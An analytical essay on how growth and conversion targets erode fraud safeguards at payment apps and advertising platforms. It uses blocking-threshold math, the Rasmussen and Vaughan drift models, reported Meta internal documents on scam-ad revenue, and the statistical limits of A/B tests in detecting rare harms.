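# How growth targets wear down safeguards on consumer platforms, and what this suggests for AI misuse protections

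## What growth metrics count and what safeguards do

Payment apps, app stores, advertising platforms and lenders all use safeguards to stop fraud, abuse or misuse of their products. These include checks such as asking for a passport photo, limits such as a cap on transfers from a new account, and reviews such as having a person look over an app before it goes on sale. The same companies set growth targets, such as new accounts per quarter or total payment volume. Safeguards conflict with these targets because they also slow down or turn away honest customers, the people the targets are meant to bring in. AI companies now have a version of the same problem, since filters that keep people from using a model to write malware also block some harmless requests.

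Much of the conflict between growth targets and safeguards shows up in conversion, the share of people starting a step (signing up, paying, placing an ad) who complete it. Friction is the delay, effort or refusal that a safeguard imposes on users, and more of it usually lowers conversion.

### One customer, several checks

Suppose Ana installs a payment app to buy an $80 coat. The app first sends a code to her phone. This step stops people who use scripts to open thousands of accounts, but it also loses a few real customers who mistype the number or leave before finishing. Those losses count against the growth team, whose target is completed sign-ups.

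The next safeguard is the identity check, which finance calls "know your customer". If a bank holds the account, US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require it to obtain at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening the account. Many apps also compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document, and the products that do this vary widely in quality. The General Services Administration, a US government agency, tested five of them on nearly 4,000 volunteers. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reports that one wrongly rejected 53.1% of genuine users, plus or minus 8.2. Two gave equitable results across demographic groups, and the other two did badly with at least one group. A growth team using the worst of the five would be right to complain about the identity check.

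Ana gets through and goes to pay. Stripe, a payments company, sells merchants a fraud filter called Radar that gives each card payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more by default. Payments that score from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk and go through unless the merchant sets them aside for review. The merchant can also turn on 3D Secure, an extra step in which Ana's bank may ask her to confirm who she is. Every block, review and extra step makes it harder for the payments team to meet its target, which is the share of payments that succeed.

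Now suppose a thief made the payment with Ana's card number. Ana notices weeks later and disputes the charge. The payment is reversed, which is called a chargeback, and the merchant or a bank usually bears the loss. The risk team's target is to keep these losses down, so it is the only team that wants more of the friction the others are trying to remove.

Stripe's default of 75 is a blocking threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which a system blocks. Raising it blocks fewer people. Small changes matter because most customers score near the safe end of the scale. Worldline, another payment processor, publishes the distribution of its own scores, which run up to 100: 90% of orders score below 5, 5% score from 5 to just under 10, 3% score from 10 to just under 30, and 2% score 30 or higher. A merchant who lowers the threshold for declining orders from 30 to 5 therefore goes from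 turning away 2% of orders to turning away 10%. Meta sets a similar threshold for advertisers it suspects of fraud, and AI companies set one for misuse classifiers, the automated systems that flag possibly harmful requests or answers.

A threshold can cause false positives, where a safeguard blocks a legitimate user or request, and misses, where it lets a harmful one through. Statisticians call misses false negatives. Some of the literature reverses these labels. The selfie test's 53.1% is called a false negative rate because the software failed to find a true match, but for Ana, a legitimate user, the same error would be a false positive.

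To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply for an account, 200 of them are fraudsters, and nobody abandons the application.

| | Original filter | Same filter, higher blocking threshold | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters blocked | 150 | 110 | 150 |
| Fraudsters let in (misses) | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Legitimate applicants blocked (false positives) | 490 | 196 | 196 |
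| Accounts opened | 9,360 | 9,694 | 9,654 |
| Conversion | 93.6% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

By conversion alone, the two changes look about equally successful. The higher threshold looks slightly better than the improved filter because the 40 extra fraudsters count as new customers.

The higher threshold isn't necessarily a mistake, because it brings in 294 more legitimate customers along with those 40 fraudsters. If a legitimate customer is worth $20 to the company, the change pays for itself as long as each extra fraudster costs less than $147. But if the victims bear most of the loss, a fraudster can cost the company far less than $147 even when the total harm is far greater.

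### Erosion, refinement and open decisions

Conversion can rise for three different reasons. The first is refinement, a change that reduces false positives without letting more harm through, as in the table's last column. The second is an open decision to accept more risk, made by someone who has the authority to do so and sees the likely extra harm. The third is erosion, a fall in real protection, relative to the risk, that nobody openly decided to accept.

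The words "relative to the risk" matter because erosion doesn't require anyone to touch the settings. Suppose fraudsters study the original filter until it catches 110 of them instead of 150. Misses go from 50 to 90, exactly as if someone had raised the threshold, and conversion creeps up to 94.0%. (Radar has a feature aimed at part of this problem, which blocks more payments during a detected attack and then returns to the normal setting.)

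Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a tradeoff made openly. Merchants choose between "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" and "Maximize revenue". When a merchant changes the setting, the screen uses the last four months of payments to project how much fraud the new setting would block and how many payments the business would accept. Under Stripe's terms, the merchant is also responsible for the payments it accepts. So the party making the choice sees a forecast and bears much of the loss, which is rarely the case for decisions inside large platforms.

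Refinement, which reduces one type of error without increasing the other, is harder to show. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) quotes Stripe's statement in May 2026 that models customised to individual businesses were catching at least 15% more fraud for early adopters with no increase in false positives. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but it does cover both types of error. With an unchanged filter, blocking fewer transactions lowers false positives but lets more fraud through, as Stripe tells its card-issuing customers. A company that reports only a fall in false positives has therefore given no reason to think it did anything other than loosen its controls.

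The most useful evidence for telling the three apart is how much fraud the filter missed before and after the change, relative to how much was attempted. This is hard to measure because a blocked payment never becomes a chargeback, so the company can't directly see whether it was fraudulent. If the company judges the filter only by the filter's own results, it will tend to conclude that the filter is right. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments, which lets it estimate the false positive rate and the recall (the share of fraud that the filter catches). Victim reports and test purchases can serve a similar purpose.

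The other piece of evidence is a record, made at the time, of who approved the change and what extra harm they expected. If misses held steady and false positives fell, the change was a refinement. If misses rose and the record shows that someone with authority accepted a forecast of that rise, it was an open decision, at least within the company, though it may still have been a bad or even disgraceful one. If misses rose and there's no such record, it was erosion. If nobody measured misses, an outsider can't tell which it was, but the company can't claim refinement either.

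### Drift towards a boundary that nobody can see

The best-known explanation of how protection can fall without anyone choosing it comes from research on industrial accidents. Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving within three boundaries: economic failure, a workload staff can't bear, and the limit of acceptable performance, where accidents begin. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. These variations alone would have no overall direction, but managers push away from economic failure and staff drift towards whatever takes less effort. Together, these pressures move the operation towards the accident boundary.

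The organisation often can't see that boundary because it has several layers of protection. When one layer weakens, the others still prevent accidents, so the weakening has no visible effect. Rasmussen concluded that such layers are likely to degrade systematically over time when cost pressure dominates. His main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments made the decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to save money or time in its own area, and none could see how much safety margin the others had used up.

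Ana's payment app has three checks in a row, and each misses 20% of fraudsters. If their errors are independent (a generous assumption), 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, get past all three. If each team then relaxes its own check until it misses 40%, reasoning that the other two are still there, 6.4% get through. That is eight times as many, even though each team only doubled its own miss rate.

Rasmussen was lukewarm about the usual remedies. He thought safety campaigns help only while somebody keeps them going, and that people tend to adapt their behaviour until they have used up any extra margin. He put more hope in making the boundary visible to the people working near it. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," he wrote, which is roughly the argument for measuring misses.

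Rasmussen's account is about pressure, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan added an explanation of how people come to see the result as fine. She studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she expected to find misconduct but found that NASA, the US space agency, had a clear decision process and followed it consistently. She called what she found the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from the expected standard recurs without disaster until the organisation treats it as normal.

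The warnings were hard to interpret. Vaughan's *System Effects* sorts them into three kinds. Some were mixed: a damaged flight would be followed by a clean one, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, so odd that a repeat seemed unlikely. The rest had become routine, so frequent that engineers took the damage as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the seals had eroded on 14 of the 24 earlier missions. In 2003 foam debris destroyed a second shuttle, Columbia, after at least 30 earlier missions had shed foam. Months before, NASA had downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item".

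Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the way an organization is set up keeps people from seeing problems, even if nobody hides anything. The senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their engineering information. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and couldn't run their own tests. A fraud team that gets all its figures from the growth team would be in much the same position.

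Her account shows that the test above needs more than a record of approval. NASA's approvals leading up to the Challenger disaster were on record, but they relied on the wrong comparison. One of the managers responsible for the boosters said afterwards that "there was no significant difference in risk from previous launches", which was roughly true of each launch but didn't show how risk had changed over the series. Similarly, a platform might approve a 10% rise in misses every quarter, and after two years misses would have more than doubled. So a record of approval should count as an open decision to accept more risk only if it measures the change from a fixed starting point, and not just from the last approval.

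### What the drift models leave open

Neither model specifies how fast drift happens or how close an organisation is to the boundary of safe operation. Rasmussen thought engineers could map that boundary for tightly coupled systems such as power plants, but he called mapping it for loosely structured work a research issue. *Going Solid*, a 2005 paper on patient safety that he wrote with Richard Cook, calls the model "descriptive rather than normative". Researchers also arrived at the famous cases by starting from disasters and working backwards. Many other organisations presumably kept their safeguards under the same pressures, but they are rarely written about.

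There is less evidence for the normalization of deviance than its fame suggests. Of the 33 papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, 21 relied on secondary data, and they describe their own framework as "preliminary and untested". They also left out finance, reasoning that motives and consequences probably differ where nobody's physical safety is at stake. That is a good reason not to assume the idea applies to payment apps in the same way.

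*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) raises the further objection that talk of drift assumes people strayed from some optimal way of deciding. This seems a little unfair to Rasmussen, who insisted that workers practically never follow rules to the letter and that a broken rule explains very little. The objection does apply to looser uses of the idea, in which any relaxed rule counts as decay.

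Platforms differ from shuttles in two more ways. First, a shuttle either comes back or it doesn't, whereas fraud losses mostly rise gradually, and a payment company has a steady supply of chargebacks to count. Rasmussen noted that an organisation can measure its safety directly where accidents are small and frequent. So any claim that a platform's safety boundary is invisible needs evidence in each case. Second, platforms have to weigh false positives, which the drift models barely cover. Sedlar and colleagues list the trade-off between the two types of error as a subject for future work, but it is most of the problem for a company deciding whether to let Ana buy a coat.

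### How the four industries earn, and who bears the harm

Payment companies mostly earn a fee on each transaction. Merchants and banks absorb much of the card fraud, but a customer tricked into sending money to a scammer may get nothing back. App stores take a commission on app sales and in-app purchases, including those from a fraudulent app until someone removes it, and the person who installed the app bears the loss. Advertising platforms charge for views and clicks on scam ads as they do for any others, and the people who fall for the scams lose money. Lenders earn interest and fees. A lender that keeps its loans loses money when borrowers default, but one that sells them collects its fee at the start and passes the risk of default to the buyer. The borrower may lose a home in either case.

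## How revenue sets the point at which suspected fraud is blocked

A company that scores its customers for fraud has to choose the score at which it blocks them. If it cares only about its own costs, the choice depends on what it loses by blocking an honest customer and what it loses by letting a fraudster through.

Call these amounts C_false and C_miss, and let p be the estimated probability that a particular customer is a fraudster. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Letting the customer through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

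p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and solving for p gives the cost-minimising rule, which is to block when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose the coat that Ana buys for $80 costs the shop $50. The shop loses $30 of profit if it wrongly declines her order, and $50 plus, say, a $20 chargeback fee if it ships the coat to a thief. Its blocking threshold is therefore 30/(30 + 70), or 30%. A company selling an $80 game as a download loses $80 by turning away an honest buyer and only the $20 fee on a fraudulent order, so its threshold is 80%.

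The rule also gives the cost ratio implied by a company's blocking threshold. If a company blocks only at a 95% probability of fraud, then C_false/C_miss is 0.95/0.05, or 19. It is acting as though one wrongly blocked customer costs it as much as 19 missed fraudsters.

That inference holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 customers scored at 95% really are fraudsters. If only 80 are, the implied ratio is 4, and if 99 are, it is 99. The inference also assumes that the company is minimising its own expected cost, that costs are similar for every customer, and that the company can only block customers or let them through. Real companies meet these conditions only roughly, so 19 is a guide to a company's priorities and not an accounting figure.

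### Whose losses count

The threshold can move a long way depending on whose losses go into the formula. Suppose an advertising platform loses $1,900 when it bans an honest advertiser and $100, mostly in complaint handling, when it misses a fraudulent one. Suppose also that the fraudulent advertiser takes $17,000 from the platform's users, and that an honest advertiser loses $3,800 of its own profit if the platform bans it. (All these numbers are invented.)

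| Losses counted | Cost of a wrongful ban | Cost of a miss | Blocking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own | $1,900 | $100 | 95% |
| The platform's and the victims' | $1,900 | $17,100 | 10% |
| Everyone's, including honest advertisers' | $5,700 | $17,100 | 25% |

Leaving out the victims raises the threshold enormously. Leaving out honest advertisers lowers it, which is easy to forget when reading about scams.

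An advertising platform is also paid for any scam ad it misses, and that income offsets the cost of complaints, fines and departing users. If the income is larger than those costs, C_miss is negative, and a platform minimising its own costs would never ban anyone. So a platform that bans at 95% must either assign a positive cost to fraud or consider something besides cost. The victims probably lose more than the platform earns, since a scammer who keeps buying ads presumably takes in more than the ads cost.

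### Meta's ban threshold

In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in articles that won a Pulitzer Prize. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. If 100 advertisers each score 90% and the scores are calibrated, about 90 of them are fraudsters, and all 100 keep their accounts.

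Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the company fights scams aggressively because neither its users nor legitimate advertisers want them.

Still, there is some evidence of how Meta weighed the harm from scam ads it failed to block. Reuters found that in 2022 the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad user experience. It told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams threatened revenue by risking upset among advertisers and public figures. A company counting only its own losses would do much the same. Stone replied that Meta has substantially expanded the staff working on scam ads in recent years.

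### Penalty bids and strikes

Since 2024, Meta has imposed a surcharge, which it calls a "penalty bid", on advertisers who look suspicious but score below 95%. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and a likely scammer has to pay more to win. To use invented numbers, suppose a thousand views would normally cost $8 and the penalty raises the price to $12. A scammer who makes $10 from those views drops out, while one who makes $20 stays and pays Meta $12 instead of $8.

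Stone told Reuters that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests after the launch, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. The lost revenue suggests that penalty bids were not simply a way to profit from fraud. The drop in reports is harder to interpret, because people may well stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much a decline in reports should be celebrated given that record.

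The surcharge's effect on honest advertisers is also disputed. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed in California, alleges that scammers in the auctions drive up prices for legitimate businesses and displace their ads. That seems right if the alternative is a ban, but the surcharge should leave honest advertisers with more of the space than they would get if the same scammers bid at normal prices.

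Penalty bids also change what the 95% threshold implies, because the alternative to a ban is now a surcharge. The ratio of 19 compares how much more it costs Meta to ban an honest advertiser than to surcharge it with the cost of a scammer who stays and pays the surcharge. A scammer who buys fewer ads at a higher price costs Meta less, which makes it cheaper to leave the ban threshold high. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Under this policy, Meta charged the firm more instead of banning it. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the firm, but didn't give a date.

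Meta allowed larger advertisers more violations. A small advertiser had to be flagged for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. The threshold formula partly explains this, because a wrongful ban costs Meta more when the advertiser spends more, which raises the threshold. But a large fraudster also reaches more victims. If victims' losses and the cost of a wrongful ban both grow in proportion to spending, their ratio stays the same, and so should the threshold. Size then justifies more lenient treatment only if the calculation leaves out victims' losses.

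Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because an advertiser that runs 100,000 ads will collect more flags than one that runs 20, even with a lower rate of violations. Strikes per ad would be a fairer comparison, and the published figures don't include them. But large accounts can also do a lot of damage. Reuters reported that just four fraudulent campaigns removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

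### A tenth of revenue, and a plan to reduce it

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The projection covered more than fraud, since banned goods include illegal gambling and prohibited medical products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" and told Reuters that Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, because the estimate included many legitimate ads. He declined to give the new number.

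The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told an advertising conference early in 2026 that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of 2024 revenue. She said the 10% figure came from misreading a document in which Meta had deliberately made its estimate broad. On revenue of $164.5 billion, her range is $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion, fairly close to another internal estimate of about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. So the 10% figure is a poor measure of fraud, but Meta's own lower range still amounts to billions of dollars.

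Meta did plan to reduce the share. In October 2024, executives presented its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with what they called a moderate approach, focused on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. They then settled on targets of 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027, according to Reuters. According to one document from 2025, the company was wary of cutting this revenue quickly because abrupt cuts could affect its business projections.

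Because the targets are percentages of Meta's growing revenue, the dollar amounts fall more slowly than the percentages. In 2024, 10.1% of revenue was $16.6 billion. In 2025, when revenue was about $201 billion, the 7.3% target would have been $14.7 billion. The share would have fallen by 28%, but the dollar amount by only about 12%. The targets also nearly level off after 2026, at a little under 6%. If Stone is right that the measure includes many legitimate ads, some of that remainder may be harmless.

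### A budget for lost revenue

Meta also set a revenue guardrail for the team vetting questionable advertisers. According to a February 2025 document, the team could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Reuters put this at about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager overseeing the work wrote, "Let's be cautious," and added that the limit covered lost revenue from both scam ads and harmless ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

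A binding guardrail would replace the cost-minimising rule. The team would ban the highest-scoring advertisers first and stop when it reached the guardrail's limit, and the score at which it stopped would be the blocking threshold. Suppose bans at 95% use up the whole $135 million. If the number of scammers then doubled, bans at that threshold would cost $270 million, and the team would have to raise the threshold to stay within the limit. Protection would weaken as the threat grew, even though no one had decided to weaken it.

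The guardrail also looks small beside the revenue at stake. According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned an estimated $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, and the guardrail is less than 4% of that. This income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads, according to the same document. Another document put the expected penalties at up to $1 billion. The November 2024 document also said that leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone told Reuters that this isn't company policy.

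The comparison with $3.5 billion may make the guardrail look tighter than it was. When Meta removes an ad, another advertiser usually buys the space, so the net loss is smaller than the removed ad's price. If the 0.15% referred to net losses, Meta could have removed far more than 4% of those ads. Meta's targets also give Stone some support. Cutting the share of revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% means giving up ads worth 2.8% of revenue, which would be very hard under a strict 0.15% limit on the total value of removed ads. But a manager told the team to work within the guardrail, and even a soft limit can make people cautious.

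### China, 2024 to 2025

China is the clearest case of Meta tightening its enforcement and then relaxing it. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers more than doubled, from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

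Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large Chinese agencies, which have special protection from false positives. When an automated system flags one of their ads, the ad keeps running until a person has checked it, which might take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". Horwitz tested this for Reuters in November 2025 with ads that promised an implausible 10% weekly return. He placed them through smaller resellers and told each one that he intended to break the rules. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users, whereas Meta's systems had shut down an earlier test that didn't use an agency. The test was small and run by one reporter, but the result fits what Meta's staff had described. After Reuters presented its evidence, Meta took down its public directory of partners and said it was reviewing the programme.

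In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. During the second half of that year, banned ads fell from 19% of Meta's Chinese revenue to 9%. The team then had to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a late 2024 document. Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. The agencies it then admitted were soon bringing in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke the rules, and Meta reimposed the freeze. By mid-2025 banned ads were back to about 16% of Chinese revenue.

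Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded. According to Stone, Zuckerberg's instruction was that teams should "redouble efforts to fight frauds and scams globally, not just from specific markets" (quoted in Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Reuters couldn't establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said.

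The figures have no control group, and the share can change for other reasons, such as honest Chinese advertisers spending more or less. But it halved while the team was working and rose most of the way back within months of the team's closure, and it's hard to think of another cause that would fit both changes so well. At 2024 revenue, cutting the share by ten percentage points would remove ads worth about $1.8 billion a year. Other buyers would replace some of that, but a successful crackdown could still look like a large loss to someone forecasting sales.

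It is unclear whether the pause was erosion, because no published record shows who expected what extra harm. The change in February 2025 looks more like an explicit decision. Managers wrote that Meta would stop trying to bring Chinese ads into line with the rest of the world and would instead "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone told Reuters that the company was focusing its resources on the highest-risk harms to users worldwide. That gives a reason for knowingly accepting the risk in China, but the people who lost money had no part in the decision.

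Revenue also affected individual cases. In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had spent $28 million on rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of that spending came from accounts with partner protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Meta told Reuters that these numbers weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

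Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, suggested a simpler rule. If a partner's violation rate stays above a threshold every quarter or every year, he told Lazarus, "you can just fire your worst-performing customers". Meta says it has dropped some Chinese agencies over misconduct and docks the commissions of those that bring in too many bad ads. It also says it blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before users saw them, but that figure doesn't show how many bad ads it missed.

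### Developments in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and that it would extend identity checks to more advertisers. The announcement does not include a ban threshold or an estimate of how many scam ads got through. In February, Meta sued several scam advertisers, including some in China. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta sent warning letters to eight former business partners accused of selling ways to evade its enforcement.

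Banned ads were still coming through Meta's Chinese partners months later. Purnell's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Tech Transparency Project traced some 7,600 ads to GatherOne, a Beijing agency. The ads were for apps that put women's faces on naked bodies. One of the resellers Horwitz had used was also working through GatherOne. In September, Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) reported that more than 300 ads that year contained suspected child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's Chinese advertising partners had placed several of them. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reported that Meta had removed about half of the 300 by 1 September and took down the rest after being alerted. These counts cover only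 the ads outsiders found, so they can't show whether the rate of banned ads rose or fell.

Several plaintiffs have sued Meta over the practices described in the documents. Santa Clara County sued in May, and *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Rhode Island became the first US state to sue, in October. Both complaints draw on the Reuters articles, so their allegations about the guardrail or penalty bids shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Meta said it would fight the county's suit. In *Santa Clara County is suing Meta over allegations it profited from scam* (Wagner, 2026), a Meta spokesperson said the Reuters report "distorts our motives and ignores the full range of actions we take".

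### The case for some fraud

In asking a court to dismiss a suit over scam ads, Meta has also argued that its terms of service never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). A more general argument is that a company shouldn't want to eliminate fraud even if it could.

Patrick McKenzie makes this argument about stolen payment cards in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*. The merchant usually bears the loss and treats it as a business cost, like rent or wages. A merchant could cut fraud to almost nothing by meeting every buyer in person before each sale, but would lose nearly all its online customers. Letting people buy without an account adds sales and some fraud. McKenzie adds that businesses with high margins, such as video game companies, rationally accept more fraud than sellers of easily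 resold hardware, which is why the download above had a threshold of 80% and the coat 30%.

This argument is correct but incomplete. Under the threshold formula, a platform should never block everyone under slight suspicion unless wrongful blocks do no harm. The formula also justifies Meta in considering the honest businesses that a lower ban threshold would catch. At a threshold of 50%, up to half of the advertisers just above the line would be innocent, and a wrongful ban could ruin a small shop that depends on Instagram.

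But the argument works because the merchant who chooses the amount of fraud also pays for it. In *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, on his site Bits about Money, McKenzie writes that in finance fraud "hits the P&L [profit and loss statement] every quarter". Scam ads appear on Meta's statement as revenue. Meta bears some of the harm through fines and users who stop trusting ads, but the November 2024 document suggests that it expected the fines to be smaller than the income. McKenzie accepts that there is room for regulation where companies "can choose to spend other people's risk budgets".

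The present level of fraud may be too high even if the best level is above zero. McKenzie's podcast Complex Systems covers healthcare fraud against the US government in *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets, with Jetson Leder-Luis*. The episode notes repeat that the best amount of fraud isn't zero, but suggest that fairly ordinary work might still cut it by tens of billions of dollars. Meta's China team halved the share of banned ads in about six months, so there was plenty of room for improvement there too.

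## Why product experiments see the cost of a check and miss its benefit

Companies often decide whether to keep a check by running an A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. Suppose the team behind Ana's payment app wants to drop the selfie from its identity check. For two weeks, only half of new users have to take a selfie. If significantly more people finish signing up without the selfie, and nothing else gets significantly worse, the team drops it.

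Under this rule, both the gain in sign-ups and the rise in fraud have to stand out from random variation. A change is much easier to detect in something most users do than in something that happens to one user in a thousand.

### How many users a test needs

The number of users needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes the general form of this as a widely adopted rule of thumb. It gives a test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two probabilities.)

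If dropping the selfie raises conversion from 60% to 61%, p is 0.605 and δ is 0.01, so each group needs 16 × 0.605 × 0.395 / 0.0001, or about 38,000 users. The same calculation gives much larger group sizes for two kinds of harm.

| Change to detect | Users needed per group | Events expected in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rises from 60% to 61% | 38,000 | 22,900 and 23,300 |
| Fraud rises from 0.10% to 0.12% | 440,000 | 440 and 530 |
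| A one-in-ten-million harm doubles | 240 million | 24 and 48 |

If the app gets 40,000 new users a week, the first test takes about two weeks, the second about five months, and the third 230 years.

A team that stops after two weeks should expect about 38 frauds in one group and 46 in the other, and has only a 13% chance of detecting that rise. Even if both groups had exactly 38 frauds, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 45% to a rise of about 45%. The team could truthfully report "no significant change in fraud" while having learned almost nothing about whether the fraud rate had changed.

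Sometimes this ignorance does little damage. Of every 10,000 people who start signing up, dropping the selfie check brings in 100 more customers and 2 more frauds. If a customer is worth €20, the change pays for itself unless each fraud costs more than €1,000. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) puts the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 at €76 and the average fraudulent bank transfer at €2,155. So if each fraud is a single payment, the company should drop the check if the thieves target cards but keep it if they target transfers, even though the two-week test would give the same result in both cases.

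For the one-in-ten-million harm, the break-even cost is €2 million per case. A check that prevents deaths could easily be worth keeping at that cost, but a test of 38,000 users per group would almost certainly include no cases.

### Harm that a bigger test would still miss

Adding more users to the test wouldn't help it detect harm that arrives late. The app records a completed sign-up within minutes, but a cardholder may take weeks, as Ana did, to notice a theft and dispute it. A two-week test can end before most of its chargebacks come in.

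People also change their behaviour after a launch. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) points out that the effect measured during an experiment doesn't always predict the effect once users have adjusted to the finished product. The same should apply to fraudsters. During the test, only some new accounts skip the selfie, and few thieves will know about it. After the launch, all new accounts skip it, and more thieves find out.

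Other harm falls on people who aren't in the test. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, note that an experiment on Google's users can't capture the effect on advertisers. For scam ads, the bigger problem is that an experiment on advertisers can miss the effect on users. If a platform relaxes its checks for a random half of its advertisers, the extra victims are ordinary users, who belong to neither group. Their losses would appear in the results only if the platform traced each one back to an advertiser.

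This kind of spillover can also make a check look better than it is. A thief turned away by the selfie check may open a second account that is assigned to the group that doesn't require a selfie. Fraud then falls in the group with the check and rises in the other, though the total is unchanged.

Small harms also add up across tests. Suppose the team makes ten changes, each of which helps conversion and raises fraud losses by 2%. If all frauds cost the same, the first change raises the fraud rate from 0.10% to 0.102%, which would take about 40 million users per group to detect. The number of users needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a rise one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many. Each change passes its test, but after all ten, losses have risen 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). NASA made a similar mistake when it compared the risk of each shuttle launch with the one before.

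### What happened when Europe made authentication compulsory

Online card payments are a good test of this argument, because European law imposed friction on a whole market and regulators then measured the fraud.

In 2001, Visa introduced 3-D Secure, which lets a bank ask the cardholder to confirm a payment. According to *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection* (2020), a consortium of card networks developed a second version in 2016 to strengthen the check while keeping checkout convenient. The new version lets a bank approve some payments from background data without asking the customer for anything. Around 2020, European rules began to require "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments, which usually means two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The rules exempt some payments, including low-risk ones handled by companies with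 low fraud rates.

Merchants complained about lost sales. Intelligent CISO, a trade magazine, reports an estimate by the consultancy CMSPI that abandoned purchases rose by 30%, costing merchants £74 billion. The 30% could mean a rise from 10% of purchases to 13%, or from 10% to 40%. The £74 billion may overstate the loss, because some customers who give up try again later or buy elsewhere, and some of the people who gave up were thieves. The magazine was covering a report from BioCatch, which sells its own fraud-detection technology.

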